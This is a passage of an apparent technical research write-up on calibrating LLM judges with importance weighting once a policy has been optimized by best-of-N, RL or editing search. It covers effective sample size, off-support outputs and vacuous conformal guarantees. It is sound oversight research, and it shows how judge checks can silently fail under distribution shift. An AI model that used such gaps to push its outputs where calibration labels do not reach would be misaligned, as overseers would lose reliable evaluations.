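|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 79 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 7.4 | 11 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 8 | 2,981 | 0.02 |

In the last row, half of the policy's outputs score higher than anything a calibration set of 500 is likely to contain. The weights in this example have no upper bound, because a normally distributed reward has no maximum.

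If the reward lies between 0 and 1, the weight is at most exp(1/β). Chen and colleagues trained with β = 0.05, for which this limit is about 485 million. With yes-or-no rewards, another limit usually matters more. If a fraction a of the initial policy's responses to a prompt earned a reward, the weight of a rewarded response cannot exceed 1/a. The weights are therefore largest on the hardest prompts. The weight is about 2 on a prompt where half of the responses succeeded and about 100 on one where 1% did.

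These formulas describe the best possible policy, which an actual training run may not reach. In the collapse onto "Thought Process:" that Zhao and colleagues observed, for example, such openers took over almost completely. On a question where the judge accepted 30% of the initial responses, the best policy would have multiplied the probability of every accepted response by about 3.3, and the openers would have stayed rare. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports a more general gap. Best-of-N came close to the highest reward possible for its KL divergence, while the common reinforcement-learning algorithms PPO and GRPO gained only a fraction of that reward at every level of divergence tested. Much of the divergence in ordinary training apparently adds no reward, so the ratios can be larger than the reward gain would suggest.

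The penalty is also not always used. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) notes that several recent projects argue for dropping it. The paper's own method keeps the penalty but periodically replaces the reference policy with a recent copy of the trained one, so the penalty limits only the drift since the last replacement. If every stage reached its optimum, the factors exp(r/β) would multiply, and ten stages with penalty coefficient β would end at the same policy as one stage with coefficient β/10.

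A KL penalty toward P keeps the policy inside P's support, because the penalty is infinite if the policy gives any probability to an output that has zero probability under P. This protection disappears if the calibration sample used truncated decoding and the penalty didn't. *SAGE* (2026) presents a stronger theorem, under which any rewarded response with non-negligible probability under the trained policy already had non-negligible probability under the reference model. The theorem offers little reassurance unless "non-negligible" has a definite size, because the weight formula lets a rewarded response's probability grow by a factor of up to exp(1/β).

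In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained on automatically checked answers, sampling up to 16,384 responses per question. In six comparisons, questions that only the trained model solved made up at most 2% of its successes. One trained model solved 48 questions that its base model did not, but failed 175 that its base model solved. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the same pattern in a small test with 30 problems, where the trained model did better with one attempt but the base model solved more problems given 64. So this kind of training mostly increases how often the model gives answers that the base model could already produce.

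This is moderately encouraging for reweighting, although a response that can be found by drawing 16,384 samples may well be absent from 500 labeled ones. The experiments also counted correct answers, and a new policy can solve the same questions as the old one with responses the old one would hardly ever have written.

### Why length matters

A language model writes one token at a time, and the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The weight of a response is therefore also a product:

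w(response) = (ratio of token 1) × (ratio of token 2) × … × (ratio of the last token),

where each ratio compares the new and old probabilities of a token given everything before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) includes a proof that the KL divergence between two policies over whole responses of a fixed length equals the length times the average divergence per token.

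If a new policy drifts from the old one by an average of 0.01 nats per token, each token it writes is typically about 1% more likely than it was under the old policy, a change few readers would notice. Over a 500-token response, the divergence is 500 × 0.01 = 5 nats, and a typical weight is e^5, or about 148. At 5,000 tokens, a length that reasoning models often exceed, the same drift produces a divergence of 50 nats and a typical weight of about 5 × 10^21.

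The weights also vary widely. When two distributions are close, the variance of a token's log ratio is about twice its KL divergence, or 0.02 here. If the tokens vary roughly independently, the log weight of a 500-token response has a standard deviation of √(500 × 0.02), or about 3.2. About two thirds of the new policy's responses then have weights between 6 and 3,500. For calibration responses, the log weights center on −5 instead of +5, so a typical weight is 0.007. Half of the new responses have a weight above 148, but only 0.08% of calibration responses do, so a set of 500 labeled calibration responses would contain an average of 0.4 with weights that high.

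These ratios compare exact strings, which may exaggerate the problem. If the judge and the humans see only a short final answer, the hidden reasoning is not part of the relevant output. The answer's weight is then an average over all the ways of reaching it, and the KL divergence for answers cannot exceed that for the full text. In one of Wu and colleagues' graph-coloring tasks, training raised first-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, so correct answers as a group became 8 times likelier, whatever the weights of the individual reasoning traces. If such groups captured everything that affects the judge's errors, the weights would be like those in the example of short and long answers.

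### How training methods handle these ratios

Developers of training algorithms deal with milder versions of the same ratios. To save time, they often use each batch of responses for several updates, so the later updates use responses from a slightly older policy and need to be corrected by the likelihood ratio between the two policies. Both policies are available, so the exact ratio is easy to compute, but its size causes problems.

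The mismatch can arise without training. Han and Hu (2026) point out in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* that, even with identical parameters, the software that generates responses and the software that trains the model can assign different probabilities to the same token. On long agentic traces, where a model takes many steps in a row, these small differences can accumulate until the ratios span several orders of magnitude and a few responses dominate the average. In the experiments reported in *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), accumulated weights could grow too large for stable computation in float32, a standard number format whose largest value is about 3.4 × 10^38.

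Most training methods therefore avoid the raw ratio. The standard choice, according to *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), is to correct each token separately instead of multiplying the token ratios together. This keeps the weights small, but Han and Hu show that it estimates the gradient of a substitute objective. More generally, *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) explains that clipping, truncating or masking extreme weights reduces noise but introduces bias.

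In *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (GSPO), Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) returned to the ratio of the whole response, w, because the reward is also given to the whole response. They take its root, w^(1/length), which is the geometric mean of the token ratios. They write that without this step, a few tokens could make the ratio fluctuate dramatically, and responses of different lengths would need different clipping ranges. They then clip the root to between 0.9997 and 1.0004, which for a response of 500 tokens corresponds to a raw ratio between about 0.86 and 1.22. A drift of 0.01 nats per token would give that response a raw ratio of about 148 and a root of about 1.01, which is about 25 times as far from 1 as the upper clipping bound.

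In *VESPO*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) object that taking the root biases the correction. If every token ratio is 1.01, a 50-token response and a 500-token response get the same normalized weight, although their true weights are about 1.6 and 145. They say the variance of the raw ratio W grows exponentially with length, so they keep W but pass it through a smooth function, W^a · exp(b(1 − W)). For responses that did better than average, a is 2 and b is 3. With these values, a response with W = 1 keeps its full weight, one with W = 2 gets about 0.2, and one with W = 5 gets 0.00015. Their method remained stable when they split each batch into as many as 64 successive updates.

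Suppressing large ratios makes sense in training, where the next batch will come from the newer policy. It works less well for a guarantee, because the responses with large ratios are those the deployed policy now produces. Shen and colleagues also show that any such reshaping of the sequence weights is equivalent to exact reweighting toward some other distribution. Applying the reshaped weights to a judge's calibration labels would therefore estimate the disagreement rate for a policy that nobody deploys.

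### Measured drift

The ratios in these methods compare policies a few updates apart. If a judge is calibrated before training, the ratio must instead account for the policy's drift over the entire run. Several papers have measured this drift, mostly for small models.

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, trained GPT-2 to write positive movie reviews with DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse responses. They measured a divergence of 6.76 nats, so a typical new review had a weight of about 860. The average log ratio was easy to estimate, but a widely used estimator that also includes the inverse ratio (old probability over new) became very noisy, because the new policy occasionally wrote a negative review that had been far more likely before training. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding* compared three ways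 of training a 2-billion-parameter chat model with responses of up to 256 tokens. Chen and colleagues measured GRPO and supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given responses.

| Source | Training method and task | KL divergence (nats) | Average taken over |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding* | DPO, chat | 0.6 | New outputs |
| Amini and colleagues | DPO, movie reviews | 6.8 | New outputs |
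| *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding* | SFT on responses selected block by block, chat | 8.5 | New outputs |
| *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding* | GRPO, chat | 336 | New outputs |
| Chen and colleagues | GRPO, instructions and general knowledge | 0.4 to 4.1 | Old outputs |
| Chen and colleagues | GRPO, arithmetic puzzles | 35 to 71 | Old outputs |
| Chen and colleagues | SFT, all three tasks | 3 to 1,255 | Old outputs |

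The last column matters because KL divergence is not symmetric. Chen and colleagues measured KL(P‖Q), the average of −log w over the old policy's outputs, which indicates how far the weights of typical calibration labels have fallen. A typical label has a weight of about 0.017 at 4.1 nats and about 10^−31 at 71 nats.

The likelihood ratio varies enormously between experiments, and the name of the method predicts little about its size. GRPO produced less than half a nat in one experiment and 336 in another. The second figure is more than 1.3 nats per token and may reflect a poorly tuned run, since that policy also earned less reward on its weakest objective than the policy at 8.5 nats. Still, the developer could not have learned from the reward that the old labels had become useless. All of these models have fewer than 3 billion parameters, and frontier models are trained for much longer,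 so the figures are a weak guide to current systems.

Drift described as "mild" is usually measured per token. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) calls drift mild for a DPO variant whose divergence leveled off at about 0.08 nats per token on reference answers for one task, and cautions that drift on other tasks may be larger. If 500-token responses drifted at that rate, the total would be about 40 nats.

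### Search and editing

Best-of-N chooses among complete responses that the old policy wrote. A search that edits is different. It may change a few words, keep the change if the judge's score rises, and repeat until the score stops improving. Suppose that for a given prompt it always ends in the same response x. Then q(x) = 1, and

w(x) = 1/p(x).

The likelihood ratio has no useful bound under optimization, because the probability of one exact text shrinks exponentially with its length. Wu and colleagues measured a base model's perplexity (the inverse of the typical probability per token) on reasoning written by two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4. The average ranged from 1.17 to 8.76, depending on the questions and which model wrote the reasoning. If a search always ended in the same 500-token text, with a perplexity of 1.17, which is very predictable, the text's likelihood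 ratio would be 1.17^500, or about 10^34. At 8.76 it would be about 10^471. If the search instead ended in any of a million such texts equally often, these ratios would only be a million times smaller.

An edit can also introduce a token that truncated sampling had ruled out, which makes the text's probability under P exactly zero. In practice, it makes no difference whether the probability is zero or just very small. Unless the calibration set contains the final text word for word, every label for that prompt has weight zero, and the weighted disagreement rate is 0/0.

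If a search picks one of a million complete samples from the old policy, the weight is at most a million. That limit no longer applies once the search edits or recombines samples, because it can then produce new text.

### Pairs of responses and changes in prompts

Many judges compare two responses to the same prompt, and the output x then includes both. If the calibration pairs came from the old policy and both new responses come independently from the new one, the weight of the pair is the product of the two:

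w(pair) = w(first response) × w(second response).

For best-of-16, the largest weight rises from 16 to 256. In the example with 500 tokens and a drift of 0.01 nats, the divergence doubles from 5 to 10 nats, and a typical weight rises from 148 to about 22,000. By the same approximation as before, half of the new pairs have weights above that value, but only about 1 in 260,000 calibration pairs do. A developer can avoid this increase by comparing each new response with one from a fixed baseline that also supplied one side of every calibration pair. The baseline's ratio is then 1, so only the new response contributes to the weight.

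Prompts contribute a factor of their own. Writing u for the prompt and y for the response,

w(u, y) = q(u)/p(u) × q(y | u)/p(y | u).

Optimizing the policy changes only the second factor. The first changes when users start asking for different things, which can happen without any training. If coding questions rise from 10% to 30% of the traffic and the mix of coding questions stays the same, the weight of every coding output triples. A weight of 148 rises to about 445, and the upper limit on the weight under best-of-16 rises from 16 to 48 for these prompts.

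Choosing a small N or a strong KL penalty limits the response factor but has no effect on the prompt factor, which needs a separate precaution. A developer can also miss drift by measuring it on the wrong prompts. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the same 1.5-billion-parameter model drifted by 0.4 nats when trained with GRPO on general-knowledge questions and by 35 nats when trained on arithmetic puzzles. An average over many kinds of prompt can therefore hide the kind where the old labels no longer apply.

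## Effective sample size and what it misses

When weights differ, a few labels have most of the influence on a weighted average, so an estimate from 1,000 labels may be as noisy as one based on 50. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size (ESS), the number of equally weighted labels that would be about as informative as the weighted ones. A low ESS is a good warning of noise. But the calculation uses only the weights of outputs in the calibration set, so the ESS can equal the full number of labels even when half of the policy's outputs have no counterpart in that set.

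### From weights to effective labels

Let f_i be 1 if the judge disagrees with the human on calibration output i and 0 otherwise, and suppose that the f_i are independent with the same variance v. The weighted disagreement rate Σwf/Σw then has variance v · Σw²/(Σw)². An ordinary average of m labels has variance v/m. The two are equal when m is

ESS = (Σw)² / Σw².

The formula goes back to Leslie Kish's work on survey sampling and a 1992 report by Augustine Kong, both of which *Stable Asynchrony* cites. With n equal weights the ESS is n, and if one weight is far larger than the others combined, the ESS is close to 1. Multiplying every weight by the same constant does not change the ESS.

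For a large calibration set, the ESS depends only on the two distributions. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by n² shows that ESS/n is the squared mean of the weights divided by the mean of their squares. If P covers everything the policy produces, the weights average 1 under P, so

ESS ≈ n / E_P[w²].

The mean squared weight under P equals the mean weight under Q: E_P[w · w] = E_Q[w]. So if the new policy's outputs have a mean weight of 10, the effective sample size of 1,000 old labels is about 100.

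In the earlier example of short and long answers, 800 labels had a weight of 0.5 and 200 had a weight of 3. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 2,000, so the ESS is 1,000²/2,000 = 500. A direct calculation of the variance shows that the weighted estimate is only about as precise as one from 394 deployment labels. The ESS is higher because it doesn't account for how errors and weights are related, and here the judge's errors vary more on the long answers, which also have the larger weights. The ESS also counts all labels alike, although the weights of the accepted outputs matter more for selective evaluation.

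### Best-of-N

Under best-of-N, an output at score percentile F has weight N · F^(N−1), and F is uniform between 0 and 1 under P. The mean squared weight is therefore the average of N² · F^(2N−2), which is N²/(2N − 1), and the fraction of labels that remains is

ESS/n ≈ (2N − 1)/N².

For large N, this fraction is close to 2/N. If the judge compares two responses that both come from best-of-N, the pair's weight is the product of two independent weights. The mean squares of those weights also multiply, so the fraction is squared.

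| N | Fraction that remains | Effective labels out of 1,000 | Effective labels for pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 43.8% | 438 | 191 |
| 16 | 12.1% | 121 | 15 |
| 64 | 3.1% | 31 | 1 |
| 100 | 2.0% | 20 | 0.4 |

At N = 16, a developer can still learn something from 1,000 labels. At N = 100, the same 1,000 labels have an effective sample size of only 20, which is too small for the binomial test described earlier. That test needs 22 agreements in a row at a tolerance of 10% and δ = 10%.

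Real data follow the formula fairly closely. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) reports the ESS for 3,973 grade-school math problems, with each response's weight based on its rank among the stored responses to the same prompt. The ESS fell to about 25 at N = 256 and about 10 at N = 512, compared with the formula's predictions of 31 and 16. At N = 512, only 0.5% of the prompts had any weight, and the paper uses that setting only as a stress test.

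### Ratios that grow with length

Reinforcement learning has no formula this simple. But the log weight of a long response is a sum of many token terms, so a reasonable first approximation is to treat the log weight as normal and the weight as lognormal.

Suppose log w has variance σ² under P. Its mean must then be −σ²/2, because otherwise the weights would not average 1. Under Q, log w has the same variance and a mean of +σ²/2, and this mean is the KL divergence D. The mean squared weight is exp(σ²), or exp(2D), so

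ESS/n ≈ exp(−2D).

With 1,000 labels, the effective sample size is about 135 at a divergence of D = 1, 18 at D = 2 and 0.05 at D = 5. The 500-token response in the earlier example has a divergence of 5.

The last figure is below 1, which is impossible for any actual set of weights. The formula gives such a low number because it includes weights so rare that a sample of 1,000 would almost certainly contain none of them. In a typical sample of that size from this distribution, the largest weight would account for about a quarter of the total and the ten largest for about two thirds, and the developer would calculate an ESS of around 10. The ESS calculated from a sample therefore tends to be too high when the weights are most uneven.

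### How many labels importance sampling needs

By the formula, a developer at D = 5 would need exp(10), or about 22,000, labels for the equivalent of a single direct one. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, reached a much milder answer. They proved that, when log w is concentrated around its mean under Q, the required sample is roughly

n ≈ exp(D),

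which at D = 5 is about 148.

Their theorem has two halves. With n = exp(D + t) labels, the expected error in estimating the average of f is at most

‖f‖ · (e^(−t/4) + 2√P_Q(log w > D + t/2)),

where ‖f‖ is the root mean square of f under Q, which is at most 1 for a disagreement indicator. With only n = exp(D − t) labels, the chance that the calibration weights average even 0.5 is at most

e^(−t/2) + 2P_Q(log w ≤ D − t/2).

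Both bounds become small once t is several times the standard deviation of log w, so the logarithm of the required sample size is within a few of those standard deviations of D.

The two answers differ because the ESS describes the mean squared error over all possible calibration sets, including extremely unlucky ones, while Chatterjee and Diaconis asked how large the error usually is. At D = 5, the mean squared weight comes mostly from outputs with weights around exp(15), or 3 million. Fewer than 0.1% of the policy's outputs have weights above that level, so they can hardly affect a disagreement rate. But a calibration set that happened to include one would give an absurd estimate, and squaring the errors makes these rare sets dominate the average.

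Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, links the two sample sizes to the quantity being estimated. Below about exp(D) samples, importance sampling is likely to fail for the average weight or the average log weight. Below about E_P[w²], it is likely to fail for the average weight under P or under Q. The second case is harder because the weight can be very large, whereas a disagreement indicator is always 0 or 1.

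For a judge, exp(D) is more useful for recognizing hopeless cases than for choosing a sample size. At D = 5 it is about 148, which does not mean that 148 labels are enough. Moving one standard deviation of log w either way gives a range from 6 to 3,500 labels. The largest weight among 148 labels would typically be around 20, but nearly three quarters of the new outputs have larger weights. The top tenth of the new outputs have weights above about 8,500, and a developer would need about 230,000 labels to expect even one that high. With a tolerance of 10%, a tenth of the outputs is too much to ignore.

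The estimated agreement rate can be 100% even when the judge disagrees with humans on most new outputs. Chatterjee and Diaconis also analyzed the self-normalized estimate, which divides by the total weight, and their construction applies directly to judges. Suppose D = 20, as for a 2,000-token response with a drift of 0.01 nats per token, and the judge agrees with humans on every output with a weight below about 700,000 and on none above it. Under the lognormal model, only 15% of new outputs fall below that limit, so the true agreement rate is 15%. With 1,000 labels, the estimated rate is 100% at least 99.8% of the time, because the calibration set almost never includes an output above the limit.

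Estimating the variance from the sample is not a reliable way to detect such failures, because the estimate depends on the same missing weights. In an example with 100 coin flips, Chatterjee and Diaconis used samples from a fair coin to estimate an average for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small at sample sizes from 1 to a million, and often gave a false impression of accuracy. For two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means 3.5 apart, Sanz-Alonso calculated that the condition based on squared weights required about 10,000 samples. With the exact mean squared weight, which is exp(3.5²) or about 209,000, the requirement would be about 170,000 samples. Sanz-Alonso had estimated that mean from 100 million random draws, which were too few to include the largest weights.

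Sanz-Alonso also proposes a KL-based ESS, which divides n by the exponential of the KL divergence between the normalized weights and equal weights. For the short and long answers, it gives 683 instead of 500. This ESS is less sensitive to a few extreme weights, but it is still calculated from the weights in the sample. Chatterjee and Diaconis warn that a diagnostic is unlikely to detect when importance sampling fails if it is itself an importance sampling estimate.

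### Measured collapses

Measured ratios can have heavier tails than the lognormal formula assumes. In *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) trained small models on arithmetic puzzles while a copy with the initial parameters generated all the responses, so the gap between the two models grew over the 40 training steps. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the ESS fell below half of the batch at step 11. The average log ratio was then only 0.15 nats per token in magnitude, but a few tokens already had very large ratios. The lognormal formula would have put the drop at step 14, when the average reached 0.35.

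At the same step, the importance-weighted runs began to diverge from runs trained on fresh responses. By step 40, their average accuracy was 0.5%, compared with 57.6% for the fresh-response runs. These figures concern single-token ratios, which are much less extreme than whole-response ratios. At 0.15 nats per token, a 100-token response has a divergence of 15 nats, and the lognormal formula gives an ESS fraction of about 10^−13.

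*Stable Asynchrony* measured the ESS for whole responses. In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model learned competition mathematics from responses up to 10 updates old. The ESS declined and then collapsed before the KL divergence spiked and accuracy dropped. This order makes sense because a few enormous weights affect the mean square long before they affect the mean logarithm. The paper's remedy includes lowering the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the ESS fraction, and with it training remained stable on responses up to 128 updates old. Certifying a judge involves no learning rate, so a developer must accept a wider margin of error or collect more labels.

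*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) uses old medical records to evaluate a language model's decisions. The model chose among 25 combinations of drugs and fluids every four hours. To estimate how patients would have fared under its choices, the researchers reweighted the outcomes of 500 real patients. Each patient's weight was the product of about ten factors, one per decision. Each factor compared the model's probability of choosing the treatment actually given with an estimate of the clinicians' probability of choosing it.

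The ESS was 2.1 for an untuned language model and 1.9 for a version trained to imitate clinicians and combined with best-of-8 selection. In the second case, a single patient had two thirds of the total weight. The researchers had limited each factor to between 1/20 and 20 for both models. Even a small network trained only to imitate the clinicians had an ESS of only 2.46, because slight differences at each decision multiplied. For a policy that chose treatments at random, the ESS was 1.0, and an estimate combining the weights with a predictive model was −1.50 on a scale whose lowest value is −1.

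Pei and colleagues also report results for a policy identical to their model of the clinicians, for which the ESS was exactly 500. They point out that this is true by construction and doesn't validate the model. A high ESS means only that the weights are nearly equal.

### A perfect score with half the outputs missing

Suppose that half of the policy's outputs still follow the calibration distribution P after optimization, while the other half lie where P has no density. Every output in the calibration set is now half as likely as before, so every weight is 0.5. With 1,000 labels,

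ESS = (1,000 × 0.5)² / (1,000 × 0.5²) = 250,000/250 = 1,000.

The ESS is as high as it can be, even though half of the policy's outputs fall in a region with no labels. If 99% of the outputs were off support, every weight would be 0.01, and the ESS would still be 1,000.

| Change in the policy | ESS out of 1,000 | Expected mean weight | Share of new outputs within P's support |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1 | 100% |
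| Half of outputs unchanged, half off support | 1,000 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Best-of-16 | 121 | 1 | 100% |

A developer relying on the ESS would worry more about best-of-16 than about the policy in the second row. But more labels from P would fix the noise under best-of-16, while no number of them would show how the judge handles the missing half of the second-row policy's outputs.

The problem comes from the derivation's assumption that the weights average 1. With off-support mass s they average 1 − s, but the ESS formula cancels that factor. So ESS measures only the effective number of labels for estimating r, the disagreement rate on support. If r is 5% in the second row, the labels can be enough to estimate it precisely, while the overall rate could still be anywhere from 2.5% to 52.5%.

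*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) presents a method for evaluating language models with judges calibrated to a small set of trusted labels. It, too, warns that a high ESS rules out domination by a few extreme weights but doesn't show that the old policy produced enough outputs where the new one concentrates. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) measures missing coverage separately, using a "support divergence" that reflects how much a new policy relies on actions the old one never took. The paper warns that learning from reweighted data can fail catastrophically when such actions exist.

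The same thing can happen without any zero probabilities. In an example from Chatterjee and Diaconis, P gives equal probability to each of a large number of outputs, say a million. Q gives about half of its probability to one of them and spreads the rest evenly, so that output has a weight of about 500,000 and each of the others has a weight of 0.5. A calibration set of 1,000 will miss the high-weight output 99.9% of the time, and when it does, its ESS will be 1,000. The alternative diagnostic that Chatterjee and Diaconis propose, the expected share of the total weight that belongs to the largest weight, also fails here. They suggest a limit such as 1%, and the expected share is only about 0.2%, even counting the rare samples that include the high-weight output.

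A similar gap appeared in some experiments by Li and colleagues. In two of three runs with one version of their training method, the model became less accurate than it had been before training. Its divergence from the initial model looked normal on text the initial model had written. But on the trained model's own responses, about 90% of the divergence came from tokens to which the initial model gave a probability below 0.001, compared with at most 14% before the collapse. Measurements on the initial model's outputs missed the shift because that model rarely wrote the kind of text where the shift began.

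### The mean-weight check

If the developer knows the true ratio, they can detect the missing half by averaging the calibration weights. The average should be about 1, and an average of 0.5 means that the labeled outputs represent only about half of what the policy now produces.

The check's precision depends on the ESS. When P covers everything, the standard error of the average weight is about √(1/ESS − 1/n). For best-of-16 with 1,000 labels this is 0.085, so an average from 0.83 to 1.17 is within two standard errors of 1, and the check could easily miss an off-support mass of 10%. In the missing-half example, the weights are all equal and the average is exactly 0.5. The check is therefore most precise when the ESS is high, which is when the ESS alone shows no sign of a problem.

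When the weights are very uneven, their average is often below 1 even if nothing lies off support. In the lognormal example with D = 5, 1,000 calibration weights would typically average about 0.6. The labels do not represent the missing 0.4, whether it lies off support or is just very rare under P.

Self-normalization removes this evidence because it divides each weight by the average weight, which changes the average from 0.5 to 1. The ESS does not change. *Causal Judge Evaluation* uses self-normalized weights in some cases and notes that their sample mean is one. A developer who normalizes should therefore record the raw average first.

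The check also fails if the developer calculates the ratio from the wrong probabilities. Li and colleagues point out that with top-p sampling, the probabilities a system reports can differ from those it used to choose the tokens. In the earlier example where only calibration used truncated sampling, 87% of deployed answers fell outside the calibration support. If the developer uses the model's raw probabilities for both calibration and deployment, every weight is 1, so the average is 1 and the ESS is n. With the true sampling probabilities, every weight is about 0.13, so the gap is visible in an average of about 0.13 instead of 1.

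When both sets of probabilities are available, the developer can also check the new outputs directly, without human verdicts. The share of them with zero probability under P estimates s. The share whose weights exceed the largest weight in the calibration set shows how much of the policy's output the existing labels don't cover in practice. In the lognormal example with D = 5 and 1,000 labels, this second share would be about half.

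## When the weighted threshold becomes vacuous

In the lognormal example with a divergence of 5 nats, about half of the new outputs had larger weights than any label in the calibration set. The weighted conformal procedure still gives these outputs a valid set of verdicts, but often only by including every possible verdict, which makes the guarantee vacuous. A confidence threshold can fail similarly by accepting no outputs.

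### The exact condition

Let W be the total weight of the calibration outputs and w the weight of the new one. The new output's share, w/(W + w), sits at a score of infinity, so the calibration shares add up to only W/(W + w). If this is less than 1 − α, no finite score is high enough to be the threshold. The set therefore contains every verdict when

w/(W + w) > α, or equivalently w > α/(1 − α) · W.

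At a tolerance of 10%, the limit is one ninth of the total calibration weight. If P covers everything the policy produces, 1,000 calibration weights add up to about 1,000, and the limit is about 111. With the same weights and a tolerance of 5%, the limit is about 53.

The condition doesn't depend on the human labels or the judge's confidence, so it produces as many vacuous sets for a perfect judge as for a poor one. It gives only a minimum number of vacuous sets, because a set can also contain every verdict at a finite threshold if the judge's confidence is low enough.

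If P gives an output zero probability, its weight is infinite and its share is 1 whatever the calibration set contains, so its prediction set is always vacuous. For a finite weight, more labels help because W grows with n. At a tolerance of 10%, an output of weight w needs about 9w labels to avoid a vacuous set. The bare openers in the earlier example have a weight of 4,000, so the developer would need about 36,000 labels.

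In best-of-N selection, an output at score percentile F has weight N · F^(N−1), and the selected output's percentile has the distribution P(F ≤ f) = f^N. A set is vacuous when this weight exceeds the limit L. No set is vacuous when N ≤ L, and for larger N the vacuous share is 1 − (L/N)^(N/(N−1)), or roughly 1 − L/N. The table sets W to its mean and uses a tolerance of 10%.

| N | Vacuous sets with 500 labels | Vacuous sets with 1,000 labels | Labels at which they disappear |
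|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0% | 0% | 144 |
| 64 | 13% | 0% | 576 |
| 100 | 45% | 0% | 900 |
| 200 | 72% | 45% | 1,800 |
| 500 | 89% | 78% | 4,500 |

The share of prediction sets that are vacuous depends on the calibration set. For best-of-200 with 1,000 labels, W has a standard deviation of about 315. When W is one standard deviation above its mean, 27% of the prediction sets are vacuous, and when it is one below, 62% are.

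Judges that compare two responses reach the limit much sooner. With 1,000 labels, about 22% of pairs get a vacuous set if both responses come from best-of-16.

Under the lognormal model of reinforcement learning, with the same 1,000 labels, the share of outputs with a vacuous threshold is about 9% at a divergence of 2 nats. At 5 nats it is about 60% for a typical calibration set, whose weights average only about 0.6. That low average reduces the limit on an output's weight from 111 to about 67.

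### How coverage hides the problem

Every vacuous set counts as a success when the developer measures coverage. Ying, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Informativeness of Weighted Conformal Prediction*, therefore looked separately at the informative sets, meaning those with a finite threshold. All the misses occur among these sets, and the guarantee allows misses on at most a share α of all outputs. Dividing by the share of informative sets gives their theorem:

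coverage among informative sets ≥ 1 − α/P(informative).

For best-of-200 with 1,000 labels, about 55% of the sets are informative, so the theorem guarantees coverage of 1 − 0.1/0.55, or about 82%, among those sets, instead of 90%. This guarantee would fall to 50% if 20% of the sets were informative, and to zero if 10% were.

Actual coverage may exceed this minimum, but Ying and colleagues also proved an upper bound that approaches the minimum as n grows, provided the squared weights have a finite mean. For a fixed distribution of finite weights, a larger n also brings the informative share closer to 100%, so the loss matters mainly when there are few labels relative to the size of the weights.

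A simulated regression problem shows the effect of vacuous sets, which in regression are infinite intervals. The calibration and new inputs were both normally distributed with standard deviation 3, and the gap between their means grew from 0 to 6. With 10, 50 or 100 calibration points and 10,000 repetitions, overall coverage stayed above the 90% target throughout. As the gap widened, infinite intervals became more common and coverage among the finite ones fell below 90%, with larger drops when there were fewer calibration points. With few effective labels, a finite threshold is often too low, but the infinite intervals always contain the true value and so raise the average. The largest shift in the simulation has a KL divergence of 2 nats, which is smaller than many of the divergences measured for trained policies.

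Outputs with exactly zero probability under P get vacuous sets for every calibration set, so their sets never miss. The theorem of Tibshirani and colleagues then applies separately to the on-support outputs, whose coverage remains at least 90%. If 20% of outputs are off support, overall coverage is at least 0.2 + 0.8 × 90% = 92%. This requires the developer to recognize the off-support outputs and give them infinite weight.

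In an early demonstration, *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) studied proteins designed to score highly on a model's predictions, much as a policy is optimized against a judge. In their larger experiment, a neural network predicted fitness, meaning how well a virus's protein shell would package its genetic material. They looked for sequence distributions close to one where each sequence's probability is proportional to exp(k × predicted fitness), with k from 1 to 7. A larger k means stronger optimization, much like a smaller KL penalty. They knew both the original and the designed distributions, so they could compute the weights without estimating a ratio from samples.

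With 10,000 calibration sequences, coverage stayed close to the 90% target at every k. The share of infinite sets was near zero up to k = 4 and then rose, passing 17% at k = 7. Infinite sets always contain the true value, so all the misses, about 10% of the total, came from the finite sets, whose coverage at k = 7 must have been about 88% or lower. In a smaller experiment with at most 384 labeled proteins, many intervals at the strongest settings contained the full range of measured fitness, making them as uninformative as infinite ones.

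Fannjiang and colleagues used these results to choose how hard to optimize. They took the infinite sets as a sign that the design distribution had moved too far for the predictions to be reliable, and suggested k = 4 or 5 as an acceptable compromise. A developer could choose N or a KL penalty in the same way, but would have to accept a lower reward.

### Thresholds that accept nothing

Selective evaluation uses one confidence threshold for all outputs, so if even the strictest threshold fails the test, the judge abstains on every output and the guarantee becomes vacuous.

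The number of labels needed to avoid this is easiest to see with rejection sampling. Suppose that no weight exceeds B and the developer keeps each calibration label with probability w(x)/B. An output x is then drawn and kept with probability p(x) · w(x)/B = q(x)/B, so the remaining labels are exact draws from Q. The binomial test from selective evaluation applies to them unchanged, but only about n/B of the original n labels remain.

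Certifying a tolerance of 10% at 95% confidence takes at least 29 draws, because 0.9^29 is 4.7% while 0.9^28 is 5.2%. With only 29 draws, all must be agreements. Even with a perfect judge, the developer therefore needs about 29B labels, or about 39B to be 95% sure of getting 29 survivors, since the number of survivors varies.

| Shift | Largest weight B | Labels for an average of 29 draws |
|---|---|---|
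| Best-of-16 | 16 | 464 |
| Best-of-64 | 64 | 1,856 |
| Best-of-200 | 200 | 5,800 |
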